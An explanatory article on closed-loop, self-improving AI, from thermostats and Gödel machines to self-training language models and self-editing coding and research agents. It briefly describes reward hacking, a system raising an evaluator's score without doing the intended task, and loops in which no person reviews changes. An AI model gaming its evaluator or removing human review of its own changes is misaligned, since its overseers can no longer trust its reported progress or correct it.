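# Closed-loop AI: systems that improve themselves with little human intervention, and how plausible they are

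## What is closed-loop AI?

Closed-loop AI is artificial intelligence that acts, measures the result and changes itself in response, with few or no people deciding each step. A modest example is a coding assistant that records which of its methods failed a test and works differently the next time. The most ambitious version is a system that designs and trains its own successor, which then does the same. Modest loops are in everyday use. AI companies are still working towards the most ambitious version, and people still do part of the work.

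The vocabulary comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep machines and processes on target.

### Open and closed loops

An electric heater on a timer is an open loop. It comes on at six and goes off at seven, whether the room is freezing or already warm, because the timer gets no information about the room. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature, comparing it with the setting, and switching the heater on or off based on the difference. The heater warms the room, the thermostat measures again, and the cycle repeats. This lets the thermostat make up for heat lost through an open window, which the timer can't do.

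Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* applies this distinction to AI. An open-loop system can carry out a plan but cannot revise it in response to what happens. In Worley's example, an open-loop paperclip machine that produces fewer paperclips than it could continues to do so until somebody retunes it. A closed-loop machine can detect the shortfall and adjust, provided that its designers gave it circuits that make good use of the feedback. Worley thinks the open-loop machine's need for an outside improver makes it safer, because a person has the chance to step in and use their judgment, and the essay therefore proposes limits on closed-loop AI.

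Worley also lists ways in which the distinction blurs. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop once someone connects them. A chatbot that keeps notes on earlier sessions and acts on them is closed at that level, even if its underlying model never changes. The makers of an open-loop AI will also go on improving it, so they and the AI together form a closed loop that includes people. By that reasoning, every company that trains a model, tests it and then trains a better one already runs a closed loop, though how much of it people carry out can change.

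Worley's essay defines a closed loop as one in which outputs come back as inputs. A commenter proposes that the loop must also feed back an evaluation, a measure of how well the output served its purpose. In a thermostat, the evaluation is the gap between the reading and the setting. A language model meets Worley's definition because it produces text piece by piece, and each piece joins the input for the next. The commenter calls this "autoregressive" rather than closed-loop, because nothing in the cycle scores the text against an objective. An AI that is to change its behaviour without a training process run by people therefore needs an objective to score itself against while it operates. The amendment is worth adopting because without it every chatbot would count as closed-loop, and the term would not distinguish one kind of AI from another.

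Loops of this kind have long been common in industry. The comments under *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* give the example of model predictive control, a method for running chemical plants and similar processes. The controller uses a model of the plant to predict, say, how opening a valve will change a temperature over the next several minutes. It tries out sequences of moves on the model, carries out the start of the sequence with the best predicted score, measures the plant's actual response, and plans again. Engineers limit how far and how fast it may move any one setting. According to the commenter, manufacturers have used neural networks in such controllers since the mid-1990s, and self-driving cars, unmanned aircraft and advanced heating systems are closed-loop in the same sense.

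Ordinary closed-loop controllers differ from self-improving AI in what the loop changes. A refinery's controller adjusts valves, and a self-driving car adjusts its steering and brakes. Some controllers also refine their model of the plant as data come in, but their objective, planning method and limits stay as the engineers set them. A self-improving system changes its own parts, so the result of one task affects how it handles the next, different one. If those parts include the ones that produce improvements, an improvement can help the system make further improvements.

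### The parts of a self-improving system

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found many terms, such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve", that cover very different aims. Most of the terms below come from this survey.

Present systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An *agent* is a model run in a loop with tools, rather than one that answers a single question and stops. It takes an action, such as reading a file or running a command, uses the result to choose the next action, and continues until it meets a stopping condition.

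The *harness* is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including the standing instructions, the tools, the memory and the code that ties them together. It consists of text and ordinary code, so an agent with the right permissions can edit it like any other file, and a person can read the edit afterwards. Useful changes to the model's weights normally require a training run, with the data and computing power that involves, and produce new numbers that nobody can simply read.

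An *evaluator* is whatever scores a change as better or worse. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, a reward model (a model trained to predict what people would approve of) or another language model. Chen and colleagues call an evaluator a "verifier" only if it comes with guarantees, as a proof checker does, and a "judge" if it has none. They define self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a version of itself or its outputs that is better according to some evaluator. If the evaluator is a poor proxy for what people wanted, a system can raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called *reward hacking*.

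The survey sorts its papers by what the system improves. The largest group, 393 papers, covers systems that improve while in use, such as by revising their outputs or their harness. Another 340 concern models that train on data or rewards they generate themselves, 318 concern the evaluator, and 139 concern systems that carry out AI research. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. The groups differ considerably in how long improvements last. A revised answer is gone when the session ends, whereas edits to a harness accumulate indefinitely and changes to weights stay in the model.

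### Who reviews the change, and who sets the standard

Chen and colleagues also grade each loop by who validates its improvements, and they distinguish three degrees.

- *Human-in-the-loop*: a person reviews each change before it takes effect, as when a programmer reads an AI-written patch and decides whether to accept it.
- *Human-on-the-loop*: the system generates changes and an evaluator scores them automatically, while people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment.
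- *Fully closed*: the system generates, validates and applies its own changes, and no person reviews them. The survey calls this simply "closed loop", but in control theory's sense the other two are closed loops as well, with people as components.

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers describe systems in the middle of the range, where a person audits an automatic process. Fully closed systems are rare in every group. This is good evidence about public research but weak evidence about the leading AI companies, since outsiders learn only what those companies choose to publish. The papers are also a sample, drawn from search queries that favour recent work, and a single annotator classified them.

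The survey's main distinction is whether a system can change the standard it is judged by. In *bounded self-improvement*, the system improves against a fixed evaluator that it cannot alter. It converges toward the ceiling that the evaluator defines, and anyone can check how far it has come. In what Chen and colleagues call *open-ended recursive self-improvement*, the system also modifies the criteria or the machinery of improvement, leaving no fixed reference point outside the system.

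*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey with the same main title, defines "recursive" differently. It calls improvement recursive when a gain strengthens the capacity to produce further gains, which running an optimiser repeatedly does not show. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification, as in computer viruses that rewrite their own code without getting better at anything. The next is weak self-improvement, in which a program gets better within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns. In strong self-improvement, the program gets better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues found no deployed system that had convincingly achieved this by July 2026. Two months later, Wu and colleagues interpreted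 the evidence slightly more favourably, concluding that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, though nobody has shown improvement that reliably accelerates.

These tests can give different results. Suppose that an agent rewrites its own tools and so becomes better at rewriting tools, while a benchmark it cannot change grades every version. Its improvement counts as recursive under Wu and colleagues' test and as bounded under Chen and colleagues' test. Both descriptions are correct, because the first test asks whether each improvement helps to produce the next, and the second asks whether the system can change the standard that measures it. "Recursive" is most useful in Wu and colleagues' sense, with whether the evaluator is fixed treated as a separate question.

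Four cases show how the terms apply.

| Case | What the loop changes | Evaluator | Who reviews | Self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | Whether the heater runs | Gap between reading and setting | Nobody | None |
| A chatbot revising a draft | One piece of text | Its own opinion, or an outside check | The user, who reads the result | Of the output only; bounded if the check is fixed |
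| An agent editing its own tools | The harness | Tests, a benchmark or a proof checker | Usually people who audit outcomes | Bounded if the evaluator is out of reach; recursive if better tools lead to better edits |
| A model training its successor | The weights of a new model | Benchmarks, other models, people | People at present; nobody if fully closed | Recursive if the successor is better at making the next one |

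The range of things the loop can affect distinguishes ambitious closed-loop AI at least as much as the absence of human review does. A thermostat also runs without review, and it is harmless.

The chatbot is a borderline case. If it only rereads its draft and writes another, the draft gets no independent evaluation, and the results tend to be poor. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding by Huang and co-workers that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. Most newer systems have the model consult something outside itself, such as a running program, a database or a solver. The survey describes this shift as "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

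*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) gives a clear example of an agent that edits its own tools. The agent rewrites the workflow and tools it uses to prove theorems. A proof counts only if it passes the checker for Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, and the agent cannot change this standard.

When people speak of "closing the loop", they usually mean that a model trains its successor. The AI company Anthropic uses the phrase for agents that design and train the models after them. Strictly speaking, the improvement happens from one model to the next, since the model doing the training does not change itself.

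### Origins of the idea

The argument that machines might design their own successors and outstrip their makers is sixty years old. The statistician I. J. Good made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected the first one to use large artificial neural circuits, but ultraintelligent machines would design the later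 ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

By definition, a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. The further claim that it can design something better than itself, and that its successors can keep doing so, assumes that improvements don't become harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. The argument also starts with a machine that has already overtaken its makers, so it doesn't explain how a weaker one might get there.

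*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a "seed AI", which its designers build to understand its own workings, rewrite them and get better at rewriting them. It may start out far below human ability. In a *weakly self-improving* process, an improver of constant ability works on a pool of material that grows richer. Human culture is an example, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire while the brains that acquire it stay much the same. In a *strongly self-improving* process, additions to the pool also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that fully did this, and concluded that the exponential growth of human culture is no guide to how fast a seed AI would progress, early or late, because its improver starts out very weak.

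In the same text, Yudkowsky expected a long period in which programmers would do most of the improving. At first the AI would work on small parts of itself, using simple, clear-cut measures of performance that the programmers supplied. Today this would be called bounded self-improvement with people on the loop, and it fairly describes most of the research that Chen and colleagues collected 24 years later. Yudkowsky also did not regard self-improvement as a shortcut to intelligence. He thought it would start to help only once a system was already fairly intelligent.

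Neither Good nor Yudkowsky gave a rule for deciding which changes a system should accept. Schmidhuber (2003) gave a strict one in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two components, a routine that deals with the outside world and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

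$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$, $t$ the present step and $T$ the last one. $E_\mu$ is the expected value under a probability distribution $\mu$ for how the environment behaves. The searcher works through pairs that each consist of a candidate rewrite and a proof, until it finds a proof of the statement

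$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1)$$

where $t_1$ is a moment shortly ahead. The machine then hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's central theorem is that, under this rule, the machine will not take the first small gain and miss a larger one. A machine that does not switch keeps searching, so the right-hand side already includes the value of every better rewrite it might find later. A proof that switching is better is therefore also a proof that waiting for a better rewrite is not worth it. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. These results assume that the axioms are consistent, and they are only as good as the axioms' description of the world.

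Schmidhuber acknowledges that even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over good rewrites whose value it cannot prove, because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine must also pass over those whose value it cannot prove in the time it has. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a checker always reaches a decision, approves every genuine improvement and approves nothing else. One could then write a candidate program that runs the checker on itself, performs badly if the checker approves it and performs well if the checker rejects it. Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Such a checker is possible if the test has a time limit and the list of candidates is finite,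 but then its guarantees hold only for the score on that test.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine because of practical obstacles in the search and the axioms, not because of theorems of this sort. Schmidhuber reasonably answers the theorems by pointing out that many useful rewrites are easy to reason about, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead. His initial searcher has an optimal order of complexity, meaning it is slower than the best proof-finding program by at most a constant factor. That factor is one divided by the probability that the searcher assigns to the program. With ten possible instructions, a proof-finding program a hundred instructions long has a probability of $10^{-100}$, so the factor is $10^{100}$. The machine could in principle remove this slowdown by rewriting its searcher, if it found the proof that allows it to.

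Better theorem provers would shrink this problem, but the system would still need axioms that describe the hardware, the code and the environment well enough to prove that "this change will bring more reward". Nobody knows how to write axioms that could be used to prove that a certain change to a neural network's weights will make it better at research, or even at conversation. Proof is practical for narrower claims. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrote 92 functions from 17 software projects, each with a proof that the new function behaves exactly like the original. All 92 ran faster on small benchmarks, but the speedups were measured rather than proved, and the agents were not rewriting their own software.

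Self-improving systems named after the Gödel machine mostly don't require a proof that a change is a net improvement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls that requirement "an impractical assumption" and offers a more feasible design that uses test results instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) presents an approximation of the original Gödel machine. Coding agents edit their own code, the edits form a branching tree, and estimates from benchmark results determine which branches to extend.

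## How can a model improve by training on what it produces itself?

Test results can guide changes to a model's weights as well as its code. The model makes many attempts at a set of tasks, an evaluator scores them, and a training run makes the model more likely to produce what scored well. The model can learn from its own output because the evaluator adds new information about which attempts worked.

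### One round, step by step

Most of these loops repeat the same cycle:

1. The model generates several attempts at each problem. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. An evaluator scores each attempt, for example by comparing its answer with a known one.
3. The loop keeps the good attempts and discards the rest.
4. A training run adjusts the weights so that text like the kept attempts becomes more likely. Further training of an already trained model is called *fine-tuning*.
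5. The updated model begins the next round.

In *reinforcement learning*, a common variant, each attempt earns a reward, and training can also make low-scoring attempts less likely.

For example, a model might make four attempts at each of 100 maths problems, and a checker would compare every answer with the correct one.

| Problems | Chance of success per attempt, before | Correct attempts kept | Chance of success per attempt, after |
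|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 100% | 120 | 100% |
| 40 middling | 25% | about 40 | 50% |
| 30 hard | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| **Solved at the first attempt** | **40 of 100** | | **50 of 100** |

The 160 correct attempts cover about 57 problems, because four tries at a one-in-four chance succeed at least once 68% of the time ($1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$). So the model could already solve about 57 problems given four tries and a checker, and the round made part of that ability reliable. Researchers would measure the gain on fresh problems to check that the model had not just memorised answers.

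The hard problems contributed nothing because the loop had no correct attempts at them to keep. Progress ends at 70 unless what the model learns from the other problems helps it occasionally solve a few of the hard ones, which would give the next round new correct attempts to train on. Chen and colleagues call it an open research question how much such training creates ability and how much it only draws out what the base model already had.

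### Games and questions with known answers

The best-known early success is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and given only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search routine uses these to explore possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the one the network rated most likely. Training then adjusts the network to predict the move the search selects and the result of the game. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. In 700,000 training steps, AlphaZero went from random play to beating Stockfish, a leading chess program.

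Self-play removed human games and human opponents from training. It worked because the rules determine who won and the opponent is always as strong as the learner. Most tasks people give to language models have neither property.

Some questions do have known answers, though, and language models answer hard ones better when they write out their reasoning first. Paying people to write thousands of worked solutions is expensive, so Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write them. People supplied about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with answers. For each question, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, wrote some reasoning and an answer. The loop kept the reasoning that had led to a correct answer, fine-tuned on it and started again. The update approximately follows

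$$\nabla J = \sum_i E\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its known answer, and $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the reasoning and answer that the model generates. The term $\nabla \log p$ is the *gradient*, the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The factor $\mathbb{1}$ equals one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, so problems that the model always fails have no effect on the weights.

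The loop did stall for this reason. Zelikman and colleagues responded by giving the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to it, and training on that reasoning with the hint removed. To avoid overfitting, each round of training started from the original GPT-J, but the latest model wrote the reasoning, so progress carried over through the data.

On addition problems, the model reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers without reasoning. On a test of everyday knowledge, it reached 72.5%, about the same as a model thirty times larger. On grade-school maths, it rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%, after 36 rounds without hints and ten more with them. Current models are far stronger, but Chen and colleagues still call the method the backbone of self-training on reasoning.

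The scoring rule could let faulty reasoning through. The everyday-knowledge questions offered five choices, so a blind guess was right a fifth of the time, and the loop kept whatever reasoning came with a correct guess. Making the output more random to collect more correct answers consistently produced worse models, because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

### The model as its own judge

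Tasks such as explaining a contract or drafting a letter have no answer key, so developers commonly score the answers with a separate reward model, which stays fixed while the main model trains. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own answers, so that its judging could improve along with them.

Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging answers, based on human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of five. Training taught it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. They count three rounds of training, but the first used only the starting examples, so the model learned from its own judgments in the last two.

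The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, rose from 9.9% after the first round to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its judgments also agreed with human rankings more often, on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. The loop is therefore slightly recursive, because a better judge selects better training data for the next round.

The win rates probably overstate the gain. Another language model judged the answers, whose average length more than doubled, and longer answers tend to get higher ratings. However, the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also showed a gain. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which suggests that the model was mainly learning to present knowledge it already had.

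Other researchers soon tried more rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method on a smaller model, whose win rate rose from 26.9% to 30.4%, 34.9% and then 35.5%, so the fourth round added little. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the win rate of a model trained in a similar self-judging loop rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9% in the third round, possibly because every round used the same prompts. These models, too, are now old. The results fit Yuan and colleagues' expectation that the effect would level off in realistic use.

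### Models that set their own problems

Both STaR and the self-judging loops rely on questions from outside the model being trained. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for them by using one model as both the proposer, which invents coding problems, and the solver, which tries to answer them.

Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver gets part of this and must work out the rest: the output, an input that would give that output, or the program itself. Running the code in Python confirms that the problem is valid and checks the answer, so nobody has to write an answer key.

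The proposer also needs a reason to invent useful problems. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never solves. Its reward is highest for the hardest problems that the solver still occasionally gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say that the rule favours moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times.

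The system trained only on coding problems it had set itself, but it also improved at maths, with an average gain of 15.2 points for a coding model with seven billion weights. Across coding and maths combined, it scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples. Larger models gained more, with overall increases of 5.7 points at three billion weights, 10.2 at seven billion and 13.2 at fourteen billion. The loop updates the model after every batch of problems, rather than in a few large rounds as STaR does. One version, built on a Llama model, occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues flagged as a safety concern.

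R-Zero, also from 2025, similarly pairs a Challenger with a Solver, both starting from the same base model, but it has no program to check the answers. The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) investigated why the system deteriorates over repeated rounds. Another AI model assessed a sample of 200 questions from each round, and the share it rated valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

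R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of the Solver's answers agree, to avoid those that are too easy or too hard. Invalid questions can also produce scattered answers, so they can pass the filter as if they were usefully difficult. Repairing the invalid questions before training raised the model's average score on seven maths benchmarks from 46.5 to 49.9, so they explain part of the decline.

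The approach has spread beyond code and maths puzzles, and the number of useful training rounds varies. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applied it to optimisation problems without expert-labelled examples. Training the solver role raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 69.1% to 81.6%. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on images, accuracy was still rising after five rounds. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) gained little or nothing after the early rounds. These loops can work without human-written problems, but none of these experiments shows gains continuing indefinitely.

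### Models that choose how to change themselves

A self-improving model can also control part of how it is updated. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In SEAL, the model writes its own training material and can choose some of the training settings. They compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam.

SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of the passage's implications, and is fine-tuned on that list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop rewards the lists that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write lists that are good to train on.

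On SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, training on SEAL's notes gave 47.0% accuracy, compared with 33.5% from training on the passages alone. The notes also worked better than ones written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model. In a second test, a model with one billion weights prepared for visual puzzles by choosing from a menu of data transformations and training settings. Its choices led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop had trained it.

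The puzzle result comes from only eight test puzzles, which the researchers chose because a model that small could solve them with the right settings. The best human-designed settings still did better. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a "self-edit" could in principle be any code, but SEAL can only choose data and settings for a fixed update procedure.

Work from autumn 2026 changes a model's weights without a training run. In early November, Franzen (2026) reported in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that MIT researchers had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to edit the weights of a very small model directly. The edit changed only about 0.016% of the weights but raised the model's score on a maths benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. Later that month, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its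 own weights, which they call self-rewriting.

The experiment used an open model, Qwen3.5, with 27 billion weights. In each session, the model receives its graded answers to practice problems, uses Python code to read and overwrite a copy of its weights, and can run itself up to 20 times to test the results. The software blocks gradients, so the model has to work out each change by reasoning. The software then tests the edit once on reserved problems, and the model decides whether to submit or withdraw it.

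The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It added 0.5 to one setting in all 48 layers of a certain type, which the model predicted would make its long reasoning less likely to get stuck. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from finishing more answers within the limit rather than from better mathematics.

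Fan and colleagues report eight sessions over which accuracy "only rises", but every session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted edits in three, which scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, in that order. Three unrelated scores would come out in ascending order one time in six by chance. The test on reserved problems had shown a larger improvement from the second edit (6.6 points) than from the third (2.5 points). The experiment is good evidence that a model can improve its own weights in one round, but it did not test whether an edited model can improve itself further.

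The ability also depended on model size. A version with two billion weights made no edit, and versions with four and nine billion broke themselves by adding random noise. Only the largest version measured how its finished answers differed from its unfinished ones and used the result to choose an edit.

In another test, Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of the model with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The 27-billion-parameter model found the damaged part by looking for unusually large values and capped them, which raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. Its change to the damaged part alone would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, but it also changed 19 other parts unnecessarily.

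### What people still supply

Each design takes some work out of human hands, but people still set up the loop.

| Design | Problems and data from people | Scoring rule from people | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | Win, draw or loss | A set number of training steps |
| STaR | Questions with answers; about ten worked examples | Match with the known answer | Accuracy stops rising |
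| Self-Rewarding | Example answers and rankings | A five-point marking scheme, which the model applies | Three rounds |
| Absolute Zero | Three types of coding task | Python's result and a formula for difficulty | The researchers' decision |
| R-Zero | No problems | Agreement among the Solver's answers | The researchers' decision |
| SEAL | Passages with questions; puzzles | Accuracy after the update | The researchers' decision |
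| Self-Rewriting | Practice problems with answers | Comparison with the unedited model | Limits on time and test runs |

AlphaZero's network started from random weights, but all the other systems need a base model already trained on a large amount of human text. "Zero data" means only that people add no problems after that training. The base model's quality matters a great deal. Zelikman and colleagues could not get STaR started with the older GPT-2, even on arithmetic, because GPT-2 produced too few correct attempts to learn from.

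People also design the training procedure. For SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement learning methods, found them unstable, and chose a simpler one. Self-rewriting has no training run, but Fan and colleagues still decided which weights the model could edit, wrote a tool for one kind of edit, and supplied a diagnosis of how its answers were failing.

The scoring rule can depend on human choices even when the model does the scoring. Before Yuan and colleagues trained their model to judge, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used their marking scheme, but on only 26.6% when it used a differently worded scheme from earlier work.

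The stopping point matters because another round can make a model worse. Self-rewriting leaves part of the decision about when to stop to the model, and in two sessions the model withdrew its edit after receiving its test results on reserved problems. Fan and colleagues still recommend that a person confirm every new version before anyone uses it.

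## How can an AI system rewrite its own program and tools?

An agent can also improve without changing its model's weights by editing its own harness and starting a new copy of itself. These changes are typically small. For example, one coding agent began with an editing tool that could only show or replace a whole file. A later version gave itself a tool that could show selected lines and replace selected text, so the same model had less to read and retype.

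Many such edits are useless or harmful, so the loop needs a way to select which ones to keep. The systems below differ mainly in how they select edits.

### An archive of self-editing agents

The agent with the better editing tool came out of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single agent, which consisted of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and the crude tool for editing files. Each of the 80 rounds then went as follows:

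1. The software picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. A high benchmark score raises an agent's chance and a large number of working offspring lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its code, which produces a new agent, the child.
4. The software tests the child on coding tasks. In the main experiment it gave every child ten tasks, those that passed this stage 50 more, and the strongest another 140.
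5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The software discards the rest.

The main experiment ran for about two weeks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and raised the best agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0%. A second run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Both runs used models that are now old.

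Keeping the weaker agents helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the loop without an archive, each edit built on the latest version, and the system did worse because one bad edit made the next ones harder.

The gains partly carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the experiment, the original harness scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23.0% to 33.0%.

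A Gödel machine would probably have made none of these edits, because it could not have proved that they help. The Darwin version relies on test results instead, so it has no guarantee that an edit is an improvement. A child can score well by luck or because it happens to suit the benchmark, and the loop will still build on it. The Darwin version also has less freedom than a Gödel machine, because its agents cannot change the code that maintains the archive and picks the parents.

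### Programs that speed up AI development

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, applies a similar search to programs other than the agent itself. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Google's Gemini models receive some earlier programs with their scores and write edits. The software runs and scores each edited program, then stores the promising ones for later prompts. It keeps varied programs as well as the top scorers, for the same reason that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its archive.

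Google applied AlphaEvolve to its own infrastructure. The system found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It simplified an arithmetic circuit in a planned AI chip by removing unnecessary bits. It also made a matrix calculation used in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

Chen and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. This feedback forms a loop in Gemini's training, because Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits and AlphaEvolve makes later Gemini models cheaper to train. The loop is slow and weak. A 1% saving on training does not make the next model better at finding savings unless Google uses the freed computing power to train a stronger model. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said they take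 months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

### An agent that does research on another agent

In July 2026, Weco AI, a company that builds agents for machine learning research, announced AIDE², a loop that improves such an agent's code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) described it in full that September.

AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program, such as one that trains a small model, together with a score to raise and a fixed budget in dollars. It writes new versions until the money runs out, then hands in one of them. That program is scored on data the agent never sees, and the agent's grade is the average of these scores over all its tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces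 the current best agent only if its grade is higher. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can earn a higher grade only by using its money better.

The loop ran unattended for eight days and tried 99 rewrites. The seven it kept raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The loop started from a pared-down version of an older Weco design, so about three fifths of the gain only brought it level with what people had already built. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

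The final agent differs from the first in two main ways. The first agent always refined its highest-scoring program, while the final one divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. The final agent also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made the typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left money for more attempts. Some of the new code has no effect. For example, one rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program with a lucky score, but the researchers replayed the test runs and found that it had never changed a choice.

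Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to select them: machine learning competitions, programming contests, research codebases and a weather-forecasting model. The final agent, from step 85, matched or beat Weco's production agent on all four, and it was less prone to reward hacking on separate programming tasks. But the version from step 47 beat it on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere. The weather result is the most impressive because the loop had never selected agents on anything similar. On that benchmark, the step 47 and step 85 versions both found the same family of improvements in all three attempts, while the production agent found a comparable one at most once.

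This run was self-improvement only in a loose sense. Weco's production agent did all the rewriting using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash. They all share a basic design, but the improved agents never took over the rewriting.

The software consultancy Noqta reports in *AIDE²* (2026) that Weco places the result at Level 1 of its own scale, "Net Positive". This level requires a sustained improvement on a fixed budget that carries over to new tasks and holds up against a fair human baseline. Weco does not claim Level 2, "Ignition", at which the improved agent would also be a better improver than its predecessor. It said it did not believe the system was near an intelligence explosion.

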